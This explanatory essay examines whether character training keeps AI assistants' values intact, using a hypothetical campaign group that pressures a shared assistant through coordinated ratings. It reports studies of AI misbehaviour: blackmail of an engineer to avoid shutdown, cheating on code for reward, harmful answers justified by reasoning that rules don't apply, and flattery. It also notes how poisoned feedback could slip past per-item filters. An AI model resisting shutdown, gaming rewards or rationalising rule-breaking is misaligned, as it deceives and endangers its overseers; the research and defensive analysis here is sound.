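Nobody can list every situation in which the campaign group might want its assistant to be unfair, so the assistant needs values that apply beyond its training examples. Anthropic's attempt to provide them starts with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company uses the document in training.

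The constitution asks Claude to resist attempts to destabilise its values through manipulation, role-play or persistent pressure, and to keep a few firm rules even when an argument for breaking one seems compelling. Outside those rules, it encourages Claude to think about its values and, ideally, come to endorse them. These aims can conflict. When members argue every week that loyalty matters more than fairness, Claude has to judge whether they are giving it reasons or just pressuring it.

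Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and averaged each copy's results on three tests. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could advance its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of serious misbehaviour |
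|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Another Claude model had rewritten each piece to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

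A possible reason is that examples of good behaviour fit more than one rule. If every example shows an assistant being fair to a polite critic, a model could learn to be fair to critics or to polite people. Anthropic researchers have proposed training a model on documents that explain the principles before showing it examples, so that it learns which rule the examples illustrate. In a related approach, Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by using documents about the constitution combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably.

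The researchers also found that Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name. They think the model falls back on what it learned from science fiction when the situation doesn't call up the Claude character. If so, a campaign group that gave its assistant a new name and a role might weaken the trained values before the assistant read any of the group's leaflets.

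Some other developers also train character directly. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into ordinary training and found that the model became more truthful and more open to correction. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trains its model Beam on attempts to make it give up its identity. That may help against a user who tells Beam it is really someone else, but it might not stop Beam from dropping critics from a reading list while keeping its name and identity.

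Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey was less hopeful, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their better results came from careful work on the data, and might not hold in situations their tests missed.

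### Whether character training survives opposing pressure

Good values at release are of limited use if later training removes them. Kutasov and colleagues put models through further reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and the gains from their methods persisted. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it worked in the same direction as those gains. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating earns a high score.

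Khursheed and colleagues taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, using explanatory documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without this character training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60% in that time and had roughly caught up with the original by 120 steps.

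Repeated character training is meant to prevent this. The forum post on continual learning suggests that developers could give a model a small amount of it every day before releasing the next version, on a schedule like Composer's. Composer's developers don't mention using any character training themselves. Khursheed and colleagues came close to testing the idea when they kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some prompts while rewarding harmful answers on others. This slowed the change further, but the models still gave harmful answers 65% of the time after 120 steps. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, continuing to reward adherence to the constitution did not reduce the cheating at all.

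Character training did protect some behaviour that the later rewards hadn't targeted. For example, even after learning to cheat on code, the character-trained models cheated less than the original on short writing tasks. This is only limited reassurance, because the group's ratings would directly target how the assistant treats the group's critics.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models also reasoned that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference to this. An assistant might likewise keep saying it values fairness while deciding that a particular critic had lost the right to fair treatment.

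These experiments used a small model and deliberately rewarded rule-breaking, which is probably stronger pressure than a pile of leaflets. Other results are mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly when the model later learned other skills, and another in which a small share of conflicting data erased the effect of alignment documents.

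### Limiting one user's weight in a shared model

For a model that learns from everyone, the developer can cap how much any account contributes. Suppose *n* members each give *r* ratings about a local dispute, the developer counts at most *m* from each account, and everyone else gives *R* ratings on the same subject. The group's share is then:

$$\text{share} = \frac{n \cdot \min(r, m)}{n \cdot \min(r, m) + R}$$

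A cap works well against one determined person but badly against the campaign group. With *m* at 10, a lone user could place only ten examples in the training data, far fewer than the 100 that shifted a model's answers in the experiments on planted feedback. But if 3,000 group members give ten ratings each and outsiders give 1,000 in total, the group supplies 97% of the ratings on the dispute. If only one rating counts per account, the group still supplies 75%.

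The developer could look for accounts that give similar ratings and count them together. But honest users can also agree. Speakers of a minority language who all report the same mistranslation would look much like a coordinated campaign, and the developer would lose a correction it needed. Neither limit would have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, since nobody had coordinated those ratings.

A developer can also watch for changes in what the model does, which is how Composer's developers caught its decline in editing. In the campaign group's case, the developer could track how often a shared model included arguments from the group's critics, but would first have to think of measuring that.

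### Why a filter misses slow change

A filter that examines one item at a time is poorly suited to catching a source that spreads a slight slant over many items. Suppose the filter scores each item for slant. Ordinary items average 0, the source's items average 0.2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the filter blocks everything above 3, it wrongly blocks about one in 740 ordinary items but catches only about one in 390 of the source's.

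Pooling the items makes the slant much easier to detect. The average of 400 ordinary items would rarely be more than 0.1 from zero, because its standard deviation is 1/√400, or 0.05. The group's average of 0.2 would be four standard deviations from zero. But an assistant that learns in use may get the items one at a time, so the developer would have to keep a long record of what each source supplied, which raises privacy questions. Even then, the group could spread its material over many accounts to avoid detection.

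Even a perfect measure of slant would not identify capture, because a tenants' union that uses an assistant for its ordinary work would also produce one-sided material, and most of what the assistant learned from it would be useful.

### What a strong anchor costs

In the earlier calculation of drift, the anchor stopped the assistant a quarter of the way towards the group's values. If the anchor pulls equally on everything, the assistant also gets only a quarter of the way towards learning something useful that the group teaches at the same rate. Members might find that the assistant never fully learns how they like their meeting minutes written, and switch to an assistant with a weaker anchor.

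An anchor also preserves the developer's mistakes. Early in their work, Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing training examples with the model Anthropic already used to score Claude's answers. These examples did even worse than the ones that had cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They believe the scoring model had much the same blind spots as Claude. An anchor built on it would have kept pulling Claude back towards the fault they were trying to fix.

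Gârbacea proposes fixing a few values and letting users change the rest. This would be fairly simple in a memory store, because a program can reject certain kinds of entries. It is much harder in the model's weights, because the same weights encode both the commitment to fairness and the members' preferences about meeting minutes.
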